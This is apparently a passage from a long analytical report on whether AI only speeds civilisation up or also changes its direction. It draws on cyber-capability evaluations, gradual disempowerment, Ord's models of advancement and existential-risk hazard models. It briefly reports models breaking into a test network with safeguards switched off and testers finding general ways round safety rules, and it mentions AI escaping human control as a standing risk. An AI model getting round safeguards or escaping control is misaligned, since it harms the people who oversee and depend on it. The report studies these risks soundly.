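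Lyptus Research, a private firm, used a similar method with ten security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). All these figures are uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

AISI has since built harder tests, including a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was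 defending the network, and a badly configured router gave the models an unintended head start. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI still considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

The ability to find weaknesses also helps defenders, who can fix them first. When AISI tried several leading models on a test copy of its own systems, all of them found problems worth fixing. NCC Group, a security consultancy, thinks defenders have access to better AI because they can use the best models openly, while attackers have to hide what they are doing. But someone has to act on what the models find. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the necessary tools and standards already exist, but the urgency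 of using them is new.

The safeguards on AI models have become much harder to bypass. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, says that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, about 40 times as long. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that the strength of these safeguards usually depends on how much effort a company puts into them.

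This 40-fold gain isn't comparable with the doubling times, because it measures how well companies guard their own models, not how well a bank or hospital can resist an attack, and it compares two generations instead of giving a yearly rate. The doubling times also don't prove that AI has broken the equal-multiplier condition. Attack may have been improving faster than defence before AI, just as harm grew faster than protection in the first row of the illustration. To show a change of direction, we would need to know how much AI has accelerated attack and defence relative to their earlier rates.

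### Cheaper hardware

Faster and cheaper computer chips are about as general as a technology can be. Yet Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised by Tomasik, gives several reasons to think such chips would make advanced AI harder to control.

One reason is that cheap computing favours brute force. Developers who can search through an enormous number of possible designs have less need to understand the one that works, so the resulting AI system may behave in ways that are hard to predict. Tomasik thinks this depends on the method. A detailed simulation of a human brain would also use brute force, but it might be easier to control than a mind designed from scratch.

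Another reason is that cheaper chips would let more groups, including extreme ones, afford to build powerful AI. Suppose each group that can build a dangerous system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it disastrously, independently of the others. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 groups, it is about 63 per cent, even though no group has become more malicious.

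Bostrom also worried about a "computing overhang", in which the world builds up more computing power than it knows how to use for AI. If someone then discovered the missing idea, progress could be abrupt, because the machines needed to use it would already exist. The same discovery would have a smaller immediate effect if chips and ideas had advanced together.

AISI has found some evidence that more people can now obtain strong AI. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, mostly trailed the best closed models by six to ten months on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap has shrunk to four to seven months. On a set of 70 tasks, for example, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. Better training methods, as well as hardware, could narrow the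 gap. AISI also cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

Tomasik thinks the internet, which made Wikipedia possible, may have spread wisdom as well as technical skill. He is less sure that even faster chips would do much more for wisdom, so he thinks speeding them up is probably bad.

### Research follows profit

AI could also have uneven effects because people choose what to research. According to the theory of "directed technical change", inventors put more effort into the kinds of technology that promise more profit. Daron Acemoglu developed the best-known modern version around 2000. In his model, a technology is more profitable to invent if it helps produce expensive goods or if many people will use it. These two influences can conflict, because goods in short supply tend to be expensive, but the technology for producing them may have few users.

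Even a tool that cut the cost of all research by the same proportion could change what people invent. Suppose a company could develop an advertising system expected to earn £120 million or a flood warning system expected to earn £60 million. If each project costs £100 million, only the advertising system would be profitable. If AI cuts the cost of each to £50 million, both would be profitable, and the company may develop the flood warning system as well. But if it has only enough engineers for one project, it will still choose advertising.

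Governments can change these incentives. In the same example, a £50 million subsidy would make the flood warning system profitable even without AI. Acemoglu and his co-authors later applied the theory to energy. If earlier research has given dirty technology a lead, further research on it may pay better, so the lead grows. They argued that a carbon tax and research subsidies could redirect inventors towards clean technology. If people could easily switch from dirty to clean technology, they argued, these policies might be needed only until clean technology had caught up.

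Strata of the World cites German subsidies for solar power as a successful real example, but warns against exaggerating what governments can do. Its very rough guess is that, over decades, the inherent difficulty of different inventions matters several times as much as the obstacles and incentives people create.

Directed technical change partly supports Toyama's amplification thesis, since people whose research becomes cheaper will often do more of what is already profitable. But AI also changes which projects are profitable, so a company that wants only profit will change what it does.

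### When institutions no longer need people

AI could also change civilisation's direction by replacing the people whom institutions depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. Companies therefore have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, and even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers will refuse an order.

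Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, but institutions still needed people for everything else. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do almost all of that too. They compare the result to a "rentier state", whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to give them what they want.

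This could happen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from workers. A general strike would be a disaster for it. If AI companies then start paying an extra £900 billion in tax, workers still earn and pay as much as before, but they provide only 8 per cent of revenue, and the government could comfortably survive a strike. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment. In the worst case, people could also lose access to land, energy and other necessities.

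AI could change civilisation's direction even if AI systems never conspire to take power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Investors may prefer AI because companies can copy it, whereas each new worker takes years to train. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon, which would make AI more necessary. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

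If this happened, the same level of wealth or scientific knowledge would lead to a different future, because governments and companies would respond to it differently. In the mathematical version of the pace-only claim, AI would change the rule f as well as multiply the speed.

There are reasons to doubt the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Institutions may also keep their habits after the original reasons for them have gone. Norway was a democracy before it discovered its large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them. The software data suggest that companies still need people too, since human reviewers limit how much AI-written code gets released.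 Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure how far the process has gone.

### A wider range of futures

Strata of the World suggests that technology widens the range of possible futures rather than automatically pushing the future in a good or bad direction. At one extreme, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone within ten years. At the other, trillions of happy people might live among the stars until the last one burns out. Neither future is possible for a society without advanced biology or space travel.

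A defender of the pace-only claim can accept this. If civilisation was always going to reach such a wide range of possibilities, and the chance of each outcome doesn't depend on when it gets there, then faster progress only gets it there sooner.

However, the odds might change if AI makes the range of outcomes reachable before people have the protections or agreements they would otherwise have had, which is again a problem of unequal multipliers. AI might also add new possibilities. Strata of the World mentions a permanent dictatorship that other countries could copy. If only AI surveillance could sustain such a regime, AI would have changed where civilisation could go, even if the date of its invention made no difference.

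### Whether uneven effects cancel out

A proponent of the pace-only claim might reply that this unevenness averages out. AI may help attackers in one field and defenders in another, or speed up a dangerous technology one year and a protective one the next. Over a century, the result might be close to a uniform speed-up.

Some effects probably do cancel in this way. A country that loses money to hackers may also gain from better medicine, and end up about as wealthy and stable as it would have been otherwise. But the average matters little if a single field can ruin everything, since better protection in 99 fields would not make up for an uncontrollable virus produced in the hundredth.

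The reply that unevenness is temporary has some support. Demirer and colleagues say the gap between writing and releasing software may narrow as AI takes over later stages of the work. Autocomplete only helped people write code, whereas newer agents can also submit changes for review. So far, though, the gap shows little sign of closing at the final stage. With autocomplete, the percentage rise in releases was about 28 per cent as large as the rise in commits, and with interactive agents it was about 19 per cent as large. The estimates for releases are too imprecise to show that the gap has widened, but they don't show it narrowing either.

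Even a temporary gap could have permanent effects. In the illustration, suppose AI triples the growth of harm and doubles the growth of protection for two years, then does the reverse for two years. After four years, harm stands at 2.72 and protection at 2.23, the same levels civilisation would have reached after ten years without AI. But at the end of the second year, harm stands at 1.82 and protection at only 1.38, whereas without AI protection would have been 1.62 when harm reached that level. The unevenness cancels out only if civilisation gets through this period without a disaster that the missing protection would have prevented.

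Researchers could help settle the dispute by recording how long attackers take to exploit a newly published software flaw, and how long organisations take to install the fix, before and after each side adopts AI. If attackers took 30 days and defenders 60 before AI, a fall to 10 and 20 days would mean AI had tripled the speed of both. A fall to 3 and 40 days would mean it had made attackers ten times as fast but defenders only one and a half times as fast. Repeating the measurement with each new generation of AI would show whether the gap was closing.

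Other trends could affect both times, so researchers would also need to compare organisations or countries that adopted AI at different dates. They could use the same approach to test the argument about institutions, by checking whether governments that come to rely less on taxes from workers also become less responsive to voters.

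## What moving faster is worth on good and bad paths

Suppose that computing and AI made every part of civilisation develop faster by the same proportion, despite the evidence that their effects are uneven. Ord has worked out the value of such a change, which for a one-year advancement depends on how good the world is now, how good it will be at the end, and whether the end also comes sooner.

### Skipping a year

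A hypothetical civilisation has five years left, worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40 units. A one-year advancement takes people straight to the conditions they would otherwise have had a year later, so they skip the year worth 10. What happens after that depends on why the civilisation ends.

The civilisation may end on a fixed date that progress cannot change. Ord's examples of such endings include an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and the burning out of the sun. The civilisation then still has five years, but it spends one more of them at its final level.

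Civilisation may instead have a moving end, one that comes when development reaches a certain stage. Ord's examples include nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. In his simplest case, someone discovers a technology that inevitably leads to human extinction soon afterwards. If people reach every stage a year sooner, they make that discovery a year sooner.

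| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Advancement, fixed end | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 170 |
| Advancement, moving end | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | none | 130 |

The civilisation gains 30 units if its end date is fixed, because it exchanges a year worth 10 for a year worth 40. But if faster progress also brings the end forward, the civilisation loses the year worth 10 and gets nothing in return.

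The same reasoning works for a smooth curve. After an advancement of size δ, with the end fixed at t = τ, the value of the future, V, becomes

∫ v(t + δ) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ, which equals ∫ v(s) ds, from s = δ to s = τ + δ

This is the old area with a slice of width δ removed at the start and another slice of width δ added at the end. The added slice has the height that the curve would have had if humanity had survived a little longer. With a moving end, there is no added slice. If value changes little within each slice, both are roughly rectangles, which gives two simple rules:

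- Fixed end: change in V ≈ (v(τ) − v(0)) × δ
- Moving end: change in V ≈ −v(0) × δ

Everything between the two slices cancels out. Golden ages and dark ages in the middle of history make no difference, because civilisation still spends just as long in each of them. The length of the future doesn't matter either, except that a longer future may reach greater heights.

These rules are accurate enough for any advancement people could realistically bring about. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the estimate for each slice is within 5 per cent of the truth for advancements of up to a year. He thinks advancing civilisation by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive, so most real opportunities would advance it by days at best.

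*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, states the fixed-end rule for a history divided into equal periods. The benefit of advancing progress by one period is the value of the last period minus the value of the first. A footnote adds that if the causes of extinction also arrive a year sooner, the only effect is to lose the year that people skip.

The moving-end rule is easy to overlook because nearly everyone gains from the advancement. In the five-year example, people are 10 units better off in each of the first three years and no worse off in the fourth. They lose only in the fifth year, when they are 40 units worse off. A historian writing in the third year would correctly report that faster progress had improved people's lives.

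This is Ord's main objection to the usual case for progress. Historians have shown that progress has made life much better on average, but their evidence does not show whether it also brings the end closer. If it does, Ord compares faster progress to skipping a good early song on an album whose songs keep getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear the same music minus one good song. He suspects that economists have missed the problem because their models often assume that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward and no end to reach.

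### Good paths and bad paths

The rules also apply when the present or the future is bad. The table shows the effect of a one-year advancement on four invented paths:

| Value now | Value at the end | Change with a fixed end | Change with a moving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | +40 | −10 |
| 10 | 2 | −8 | −10 |
| 10 | −50 | −60 | −10 |
| −10 | −50 | −40 | +10 |

Suppose first that life improves from 10 to 50. Most advocates of progress see the world this way, and they are right to want progress sooner if the date of the end is fixed. If faster progress also brings the end forward, we lose 10 units of value, even though the path is excellent.

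When value falls from 10 to 2, as an ecological critic might expect, an advancement is bad whether the end is fixed or moves. If the end is fixed, people trade a year in a healthy world for an extra year in a damaged one. If it moves, they lose the healthy year and get no extra year in return, which is slightly worse because a year in the damaged world is still worth 2.

The path from 10 to −50 might represent a free society that eventually becomes a cruel dictatorship. If the dictatorship lasts until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, reaching it a year sooner makes people suffer under it for an extra year. If it destroys itself after a century, they suffer under it for a century no matter when it begins, and by reaching it a year sooner they lose only one good year beforehand.

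The last entry in the table may be surprising, because it means that hurrying towards something even worse can be good. If every year is bad and the end moves, hurrying removes a bad year. Suppose that a civilisation's last five years are worth −10, −20, −30, −40 and −50, a total of −150. After a one-year advancement with a moving end, only four years are left, worth −20, −30, −40 and −50, a total of −140. People are worse off by 10 in each of the first four years, but nobody has to live through a fifth year worth −50.

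This result depends on treating an empty world as worth zero, and therefore as better than a world with more bad than good. It also means imposing extra misery on people alive today so that others avoid something worse later. Someone who refuses to trade one group's suffering against another's can reject the conclusion, but only by giving up summing value across time.

A more hopeful path can also start from a bad present. Suppose the suffering of farmed animals makes the present worth −10, but moral and technological progress will end factory farming and the final years will be worth 50. A one-year advancement is then worth +60 with a fixed end and +10 with a moving one. This is an unusual argument for progress because it depends on the present being terrible, while most advocates of progress think life is already good and getting better.

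### When we don't know what kind of end to expect

Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He wants researchers to work out what would have to be true for an advancement to be good. We can get a simple answer by supposing that the end is fixed with probability p and otherwise moves. On average, a one-year advancement then changes the value of the future by

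p × v(τ) − v(0)

If the present is worth 10 a year and the final years are worth 50, the advancement is good on average whenever the chance of a fixed end is above 20 per cent. If the final years are worth 100, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. So an optimist who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself can still have a reason to speed up, if the final years are good enough and the end has a reasonable chance of being fixed. If value falls from 10 to 2, the advancement is bad on average whatever the chance of a fixed end.

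The formula also works if the end moves by only part of a year. Suppose reaching every stage one year sooner brings the end forward by 0.8 years. People then gain 0.2 years at the final level, which is worth 10 units if that level is 50. That equals the value of the year they skipped, so p can also stand for the share of the year they get back.

All this assumes that faster progress affects when the end comes only by making everything happen sooner. But it might also help people avoid some dangers, or leave them exposed to others for less time, which would change the chance of catastrophe.

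### Reaching a cliff one year sooner

Hagens warned that AI would take humanity more efficiently to the same cliff. If humanity would have gone over that cliff without AI, AI is not responsible for most of what humanity loses by going over.

Suppose the world is worth 10 units a year, and civilisation will destroy itself in 200 years when it could have lasted a million. Humanity would then lose almost 10 million units. If the destruction came after 199 years instead, humanity would lose 10 more. The loss of almost 10 million happens either way, so it cannot be a reason to prefer either date.

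The ten units stand for a year in the life of the whole world, currently about eight billion people. It therefore matters when we reach the cliff, but blaming faster progress for the loss of a million years greatly overstates the harm it does.

The calculation changes if people could have used the extra year to turn away from the cliff. If the year gave them even a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, then without it they would lose another 1,000 units on average, 100 times the value of the year itself. But in that case, moving faster has affected where civilisation goes as well as when it gets there.

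### A lasting speed-up

A one-year advancement skips a single year, whereas a speed-up shortens every stage of history. If civilisation develops γ times as fast and its end comes correspondingly earlier, it goes through the same stages but spends only 1/γ as long in each. The value of the future then falls from V to V/γ, a drop of about 1 per cent for a 1 per cent speed-up.

With a fixed end, civilisation reaches its final stage early and has time left over. Ord assumes that it spends this time at roughly its final level. For a small speed-up, this gives

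change in V ≈ (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ

where v̄ is the average value per year over the whole future. The final level matters here by comparison with the average, rather than with the present, because a speed-up takes a little time from every stage and adds it all at the end.

The table shows what this implies for the four invented futures from the beginning of the report if the pace doubles, assuming that civilisation stays at its final level for any time left over.

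| Future | Original total | Total at double pace, moving end | Total at double pace, fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline (10 to 6) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Easing misery (−10 to −2) | −6,000 | −3,000 | −4,000 |
| Short bloom (10 to 20) | 1,500 | 750 | 1,750 |
| Pleasant plateau (always 11) | 11,000 | 5,500 | 11,000 |

Whichever kind of end they expect, someone who expects the slow decline should oppose a speed-up, and someone who expects the easing misery should welcome one. For the short bloom, whether a speed-up is good depends on the kind of end. If an asteroid is due in 100 years, faster progress gives people longer to enjoy the best conditions before it arrives. If they are going to destroy themselves when they reach a certain technology, doubling the pace halves the time they have.

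With a moving end, a speed-up can never turn a good future into a bad one, because dividing a positive total by γ leaves it positive. With a fixed end it can, even if events happen in the same order. Suppose that civilisation is worth 10 a year for 900 years and then −50 a year for a century, until a fixed end. Its total value is 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000. If everything happens twice as fast, the good period lasts only 450 years and the bad one fills the remaining 550, so the total is 4,500 − 27,500 = −23,000.

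A speed-up also differs from an advancement in that its effect grows with the length of the future. On the pleasant plateau with a moving end, a one-year advancement causes a loss of 11 units, whether the plateau lasts for 1,000 years or a million. A 1 per cent speed-up causes a loss of about 109 units if the plateau lasts for 1,000 years and about 109,000 if it lasts for a million.

### Plateaus

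Christiano doubted that pace matters much in the long run because he expected progress to slow almost to nothing. Some limit of this kind seems likely, because even at 1 per cent annual growth, the economy would be about 10^43 times its present size after 10,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with finite energy and matter.

Suppose that value rises from 10 to 50 over 1,000 years and stays at 50 until the sun burns out. Advancing progress by one year is then worth 40 units, because the end date is fixed and civilisation gets an extra year at 50 in place of one at about 10. This holds even though the advancement makes no difference to someone born a million years from now.

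Ord therefore replies that the height of the plateau matters, even though its length does not. An advancement is worth very little if future people are only a little better off than people today, but it could be worth a great deal if they are far more numerous or have far better lives.

Greaves and MacAskill expect human welfare to level off within the next few thousand years if the population stays about the same and future people have similar capacities for wellbeing. In that case, an advancement would bring only modest benefits. But suppose that humanity settles the galaxy and, at the end of civilisation, 10^17 people are living lives ten times as good as today's. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that one extra year of such a civilisation would be worth more than 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone now alive. That figure is cautious, since the ratio is well over a million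 if eight billion people each live for 75 years.

A one-year advancement could therefore be worth an enormous amount, as Ord says, even though it would hardly change the total value of the future in proportion, as Christiano says. A later version of *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) cites estimates that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could support 10^25 lives per century, compared with 10^10 on Earth, and could last for 10^11 centuries. If those lives were as good as ours, one extra year of that civilisation would be worth as much as a million billion years of the present world, but it would be only one ten-trillionth of the civilisation's history.

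Value may never plateau. Ord suggests that it might instead grow roughly with the cube of time, as settlers spread out in every direction and occupy a larger volume of space. The final years would then be the most valuable, and if the end date is fixed, an advancement would add more of them.

The lead gained from an advancement might also run out before the end. Civilisation may eventually have to wait for something it can't hurry, such as a ship that takes centuries to reach another star. People who arrive at the launch site a year early spend an extra year waiting. Here, Ord replaces the final value in the fixed-end rule with the value at the time when the lead disappears. If the world is worth 10 now and will be worth 30 when the waiting begins, a one-year advancement gains 20 units. It no longer matters whether the end is fixed or moving, because the advancement stops affecting the schedule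 long before the end.

### If settling space multiplies suffering

An extra year in a settled galaxy would be an enormous harm instead of an enormous benefit if life there is bad. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values shape it. He considers it far from certain that they will.

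Tomasik worries that settlers might turn other planets into habitats for wild animals, many of which would lead painful lives, or deliberately seed life throughout the galaxy. They might also use their computing power to run simulations containing minds that can suffer. *Omelas and Space Colonization*, on the website Reducing Suffering, makes the general point that more computing power brings more ability to create suffering. The title refers to Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child.

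Suppose the present world is worth 10 units a year and a settled galaxy would be worth −1 billion. If the galactic civilisation lasts until the stars burn out on a fixed date, settling the galaxy a year sooner adds a year of suffering and loses about a billion units. If it instead lasts for a set length of time after it begins, settling a year sooner only removes one year of the present world, which loses 10 units. Anyone who fears this future should therefore care a great deal about what would end it. The date when the stars burn out is about as fixed as an end can be, so speed looks especially dangerous to them.

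More suffering does not by itself make the value of the future negative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that would create 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contained 10^35 happy ones. This would be an astronomical amount of suffering, but there would still be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. A classical utilitarian would probably want such a future to last longer, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would not.

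For a person who counts only suffering, the curve can never rise above zero. With a moving end, an advancement is then always good or neutral, because it removes a year whose value was at most zero. With a fixed end, it is bad if there will be more suffering per year at the end than there is now. Peppiatt's book *The Case Against The Stars* develops the suffering-focused criticism of space settlement. Tomasik recommends a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue space settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

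### Counting by the calendar

The results so far measure value per calendar year. If civilisation passes through a stage in 50 years instead of 100, people spend half as many years in it, and faster technological progress does not let them fit more living into each year.

Digital minds might be an exception. Suppose a community of conscious computer programs runs twice as fast as before, so its members think, talk and enjoy themselves twice as much in each calendar year. If their history also unfolds twice as fast, they have the same experiences in half the time. Each stage is half as long but contains twice as much value per year, so the total stays at V instead of falling to V/2, because no experiences are lost.

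Something similar is true if value comes from using up a fixed stock of resources. Ord notes that a newly settled star system might provide a fixed amount of material or energy, rather than a steady flow of benefits. If it has enough for a trillion good lives, people could live those lives over a million years or half a million, and the number of lives would be the same unless hurrying led people to use the resources less efficiently.

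### Counting later years for less

Ord also counts a unit of value equally whenever it occurs. Many economists apply a discount rate, which makes later value count for less. There are good reasons to discount money. People can invest a pound they receive today, and if their descendants are richer, an extra pound will matter less to them. These reasons do not apply to v(t), because it measures how good life is rather than how much money people have.

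Another reason sometimes given for discounting is that people prefer good things to come sooner. Ord replies that experiments suggest people are roughly indifferent to timing when they choose benefits for others, such as future generations. Most moral philosophers agree that when a person lives does not affect how much her wellbeing matters. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of experts on discounting in which 38 per cent favoured a rate of zero or very close to it. Among the rest, the median was 1 per cent a year.

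Even a rate of 1 per cent has drastic effects. A year of happiness 1,000 years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a year of happiness today. With a fixed end that far away, the extra year at the end would be worth almost nothing. But discounting also creates a new reason to hurry, because everything that still happens will happen a year sooner and will therefore count for about 1 per cent more. With a moving end and a discount rate ρ, the effect of a one-year advancement is

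change in V ≈ ρV − v(0)

where V is now the discounted value of the future. Suppose that life is worth 10 a year for the next century and then 50 a year for 900 years. The discounted total at 1 per cent is about 2,470. Bringing it all forward by a year adds about 25, and skipping the present year costs 10, so the advancement gains about 15 units. Without discounting, it would have lost 10.

Ord finds this defence of progress troubling. He thinks faster progress amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" if it leaves people with less in total and looks good only because later losses count for less.

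Discounting has the opposite effect on a bad path. If every value in the example were negative, with life worth −10 a year for a century and −50 a year after that, the advancement would gain 10 units without discounting and lose about 15 with it. This may help explain why the last entry in the earlier table seems odd. Most people would rather put off something terrible, even if waiting meant an extra bad year first. A person who discounts future suffering can make sense of that preference, but Ord's framework does not allow for it.

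### Slower progress and no progress

If the present is good and faster progress brings humanity's end forward, advancing progress by a year is bad and delaying it by a year is good. Ord says his argument compares one path with the same path followed sooner, so it doesn't imply that humanity should stop developing altogether. Progress may still be better than stasis, he says, even if it eventually brings about humanity's end.

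Suppose the value of each year rises steadily from 10 to 50 over the next century, after which civilisation destroys itself. The total value is 3,000. If people stood still for the first 50 years and then carried on as before, they would add 500 and lose nothing. But if they never started again, and a natural disaster ended civilisation after 200 years, the total would be only 2,000. Civilisation would last twice as long, but each year would still be worth only 10.

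Stasis could also be the better choice. If the world could stay at 10 for 400 years, its total would be 4,000, more than progress would have achieved. To compare the two, we need to know how long a society without progress would last, which neither of the rules for an advancement includes. Ord adds that if progress is fragile, people may need to protect it. A pause meant to last one year could be harmful if nobody managed to end it.

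## How pace affects the chance of catastrophe

Ord's rules give the value of an advancement if we know when civilisation will end. Nobody does, and faster progress might change the chance of a catastrophe as well as its date. Whether faster progress raises or lowers that chance depends largely on whether people face state risks or transition risks.

### State risk and transition risk

A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as civilisation stays in a given condition. Nuclear war is an example. In any year when rival countries keep missiles ready to launch, a false alarm could start a war, so twenty such years are more dangerous than ten.

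A transition risk is a danger people face once, when they first try or introduce a new technology. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If that danger had been real, waiting until 1955 would not by itself have made the test safer. Bostrom distinguished the two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risks "step risks".

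Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation is 0.5 per cent a year until countries find a reliable way to prevent one. If that takes 40 years, the total chance is about 18 per cent. If faster progress cuts the wait to 20 years, the total is just under 10 per cent. But if an untested technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, that chance is the same whether people first use it in 40 years or in 20.

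Some technologies carry both transition risk and state risk. A company that switches on a new kind of AI system runs a transition risk, because nobody knows how the system will behave. If the system stays in use and could escape human control in any later year, it also poses a state risk.

### Adding up the danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use an economic model to work out how pace affects the chance of an existential catastrophe. They start with the hazard rate, δ(t), which is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens at time t if none has happened yet. The chance that civilisation never suffers one is

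S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt, from t = 0 to ∞

X is the total hazard, added up over all of future time. Civilisation has a chance of lasting only if this total is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero, and it has to fall fast enough. Here are three invented futures that all start with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year:

| Hazard rate | Total hazard | Chance of avoiding catastrophe forever |
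|---|---|---|
| Halves every century | 0.144 | 87% |
| Stays at 0.1% a year | infinite | 0 |
| Is 0.1/(100 + t) after t years | infinite | 0 |

In the last of these futures, the world becomes steadily safer. The hazard rate halves in the first century and is a tenth of its original level after 900 years. Civilisation has a 63 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but catastrophe is still certain in the end because the hazard falls too slowly.

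The model leaves out natural dangers such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of such dangers wiping out humanity in any given year is less than 1 in 870,000.

### Less time at each dangerous stage

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A higher level may be more dangerous, because more people can engineer viruses, or less dangerous, because everyone has better vaccines. Since civilisation passes through every level once, we can add up the hazard level by level instead of year by year:

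X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Ȧ is the rate at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time that civilisation spends at each level. Moving faster reduces that time and therefore reduces the total. The table shows how this works for an invented civilisation that becomes perfectly safe after three dangerous stages:

| Stage | Hazard per year | Years at today's pace | Hazard added | Years at double pace | Hazard added |
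|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Peak | 0.4% | 50 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 150 | 0.30 | 75 | 0.15 |

Doubling the pace raises civilisation's overall chance of survival from 74 to 86 per cent. People alive at the time might find this hard to believe, because thirty years from now they would face a hazard of 0.4 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent, and they could correctly blame faster progress for the increase.

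An advancement has a similar effect, because it removes a period from the hazard curve. This is a reason to doubt Christiano's conclusion from his thought experiment about 1800 and 1900. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have destroyed civilisation, so his example skips a century with almost no state risk. By contrast, replacing the world of 1950 with the world of 2000 would have skipped most of the Cold War and its risk of nuclear war.

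By the same reasoning, stopping progress is dangerous. A civilisation whose hazard stayed at 0.1 per cent a year forever would last 1,000 years on average, and would certainly destroy itself eventually. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

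These results assume that an acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can go wrong if it doesn't. In their example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a factor that falls with the calendar, as it might if treaties and safety rules improved at their own speed. We can scale their example down so that the hazard starts at 5 per cent a year:

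δ(t) = 0.05 × A(t) × (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 0.1 and civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. The chance of surviving the first century is about 40 per cent. The faster growth fails the equal-multiplier condition because it speeds up technology but not safety rules.

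### Why richer people might choose safety

The simple model doesn't explain why the hazard should fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, someone who recommends going faster is merely hoping that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that it might, because people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer.

In the fuller version of the model, A is the most that people could consume, and x is the share of this that they choose to consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by doing without dangerous methods of production. The hazard rate is

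δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so that better technology is always more dangerous if people make no extra effort. They also assume that β is greater than both α and 1. In their simulation, α = 1 and β = 2. The table shows what people could then do if technology doubled, starting from a world in which they consume everything:

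| Share consumed | Consumption (before = 100) | Hazard (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 200 |
| 71% | 141 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

People can become twice as rich and face twice the danger, become 41 per cent richer without any increase in danger, or stay as rich as they were and halve the danger.

Whether people choose more consumption or more safety depends on how much they value an extra pound. A poor society gains a lot from more consumption, so it accepts the danger and spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As it grows richer, it gains less from each extra pound and has more to lose if everyone dies, so it spends more and more on safety and the hazard eventually falls.

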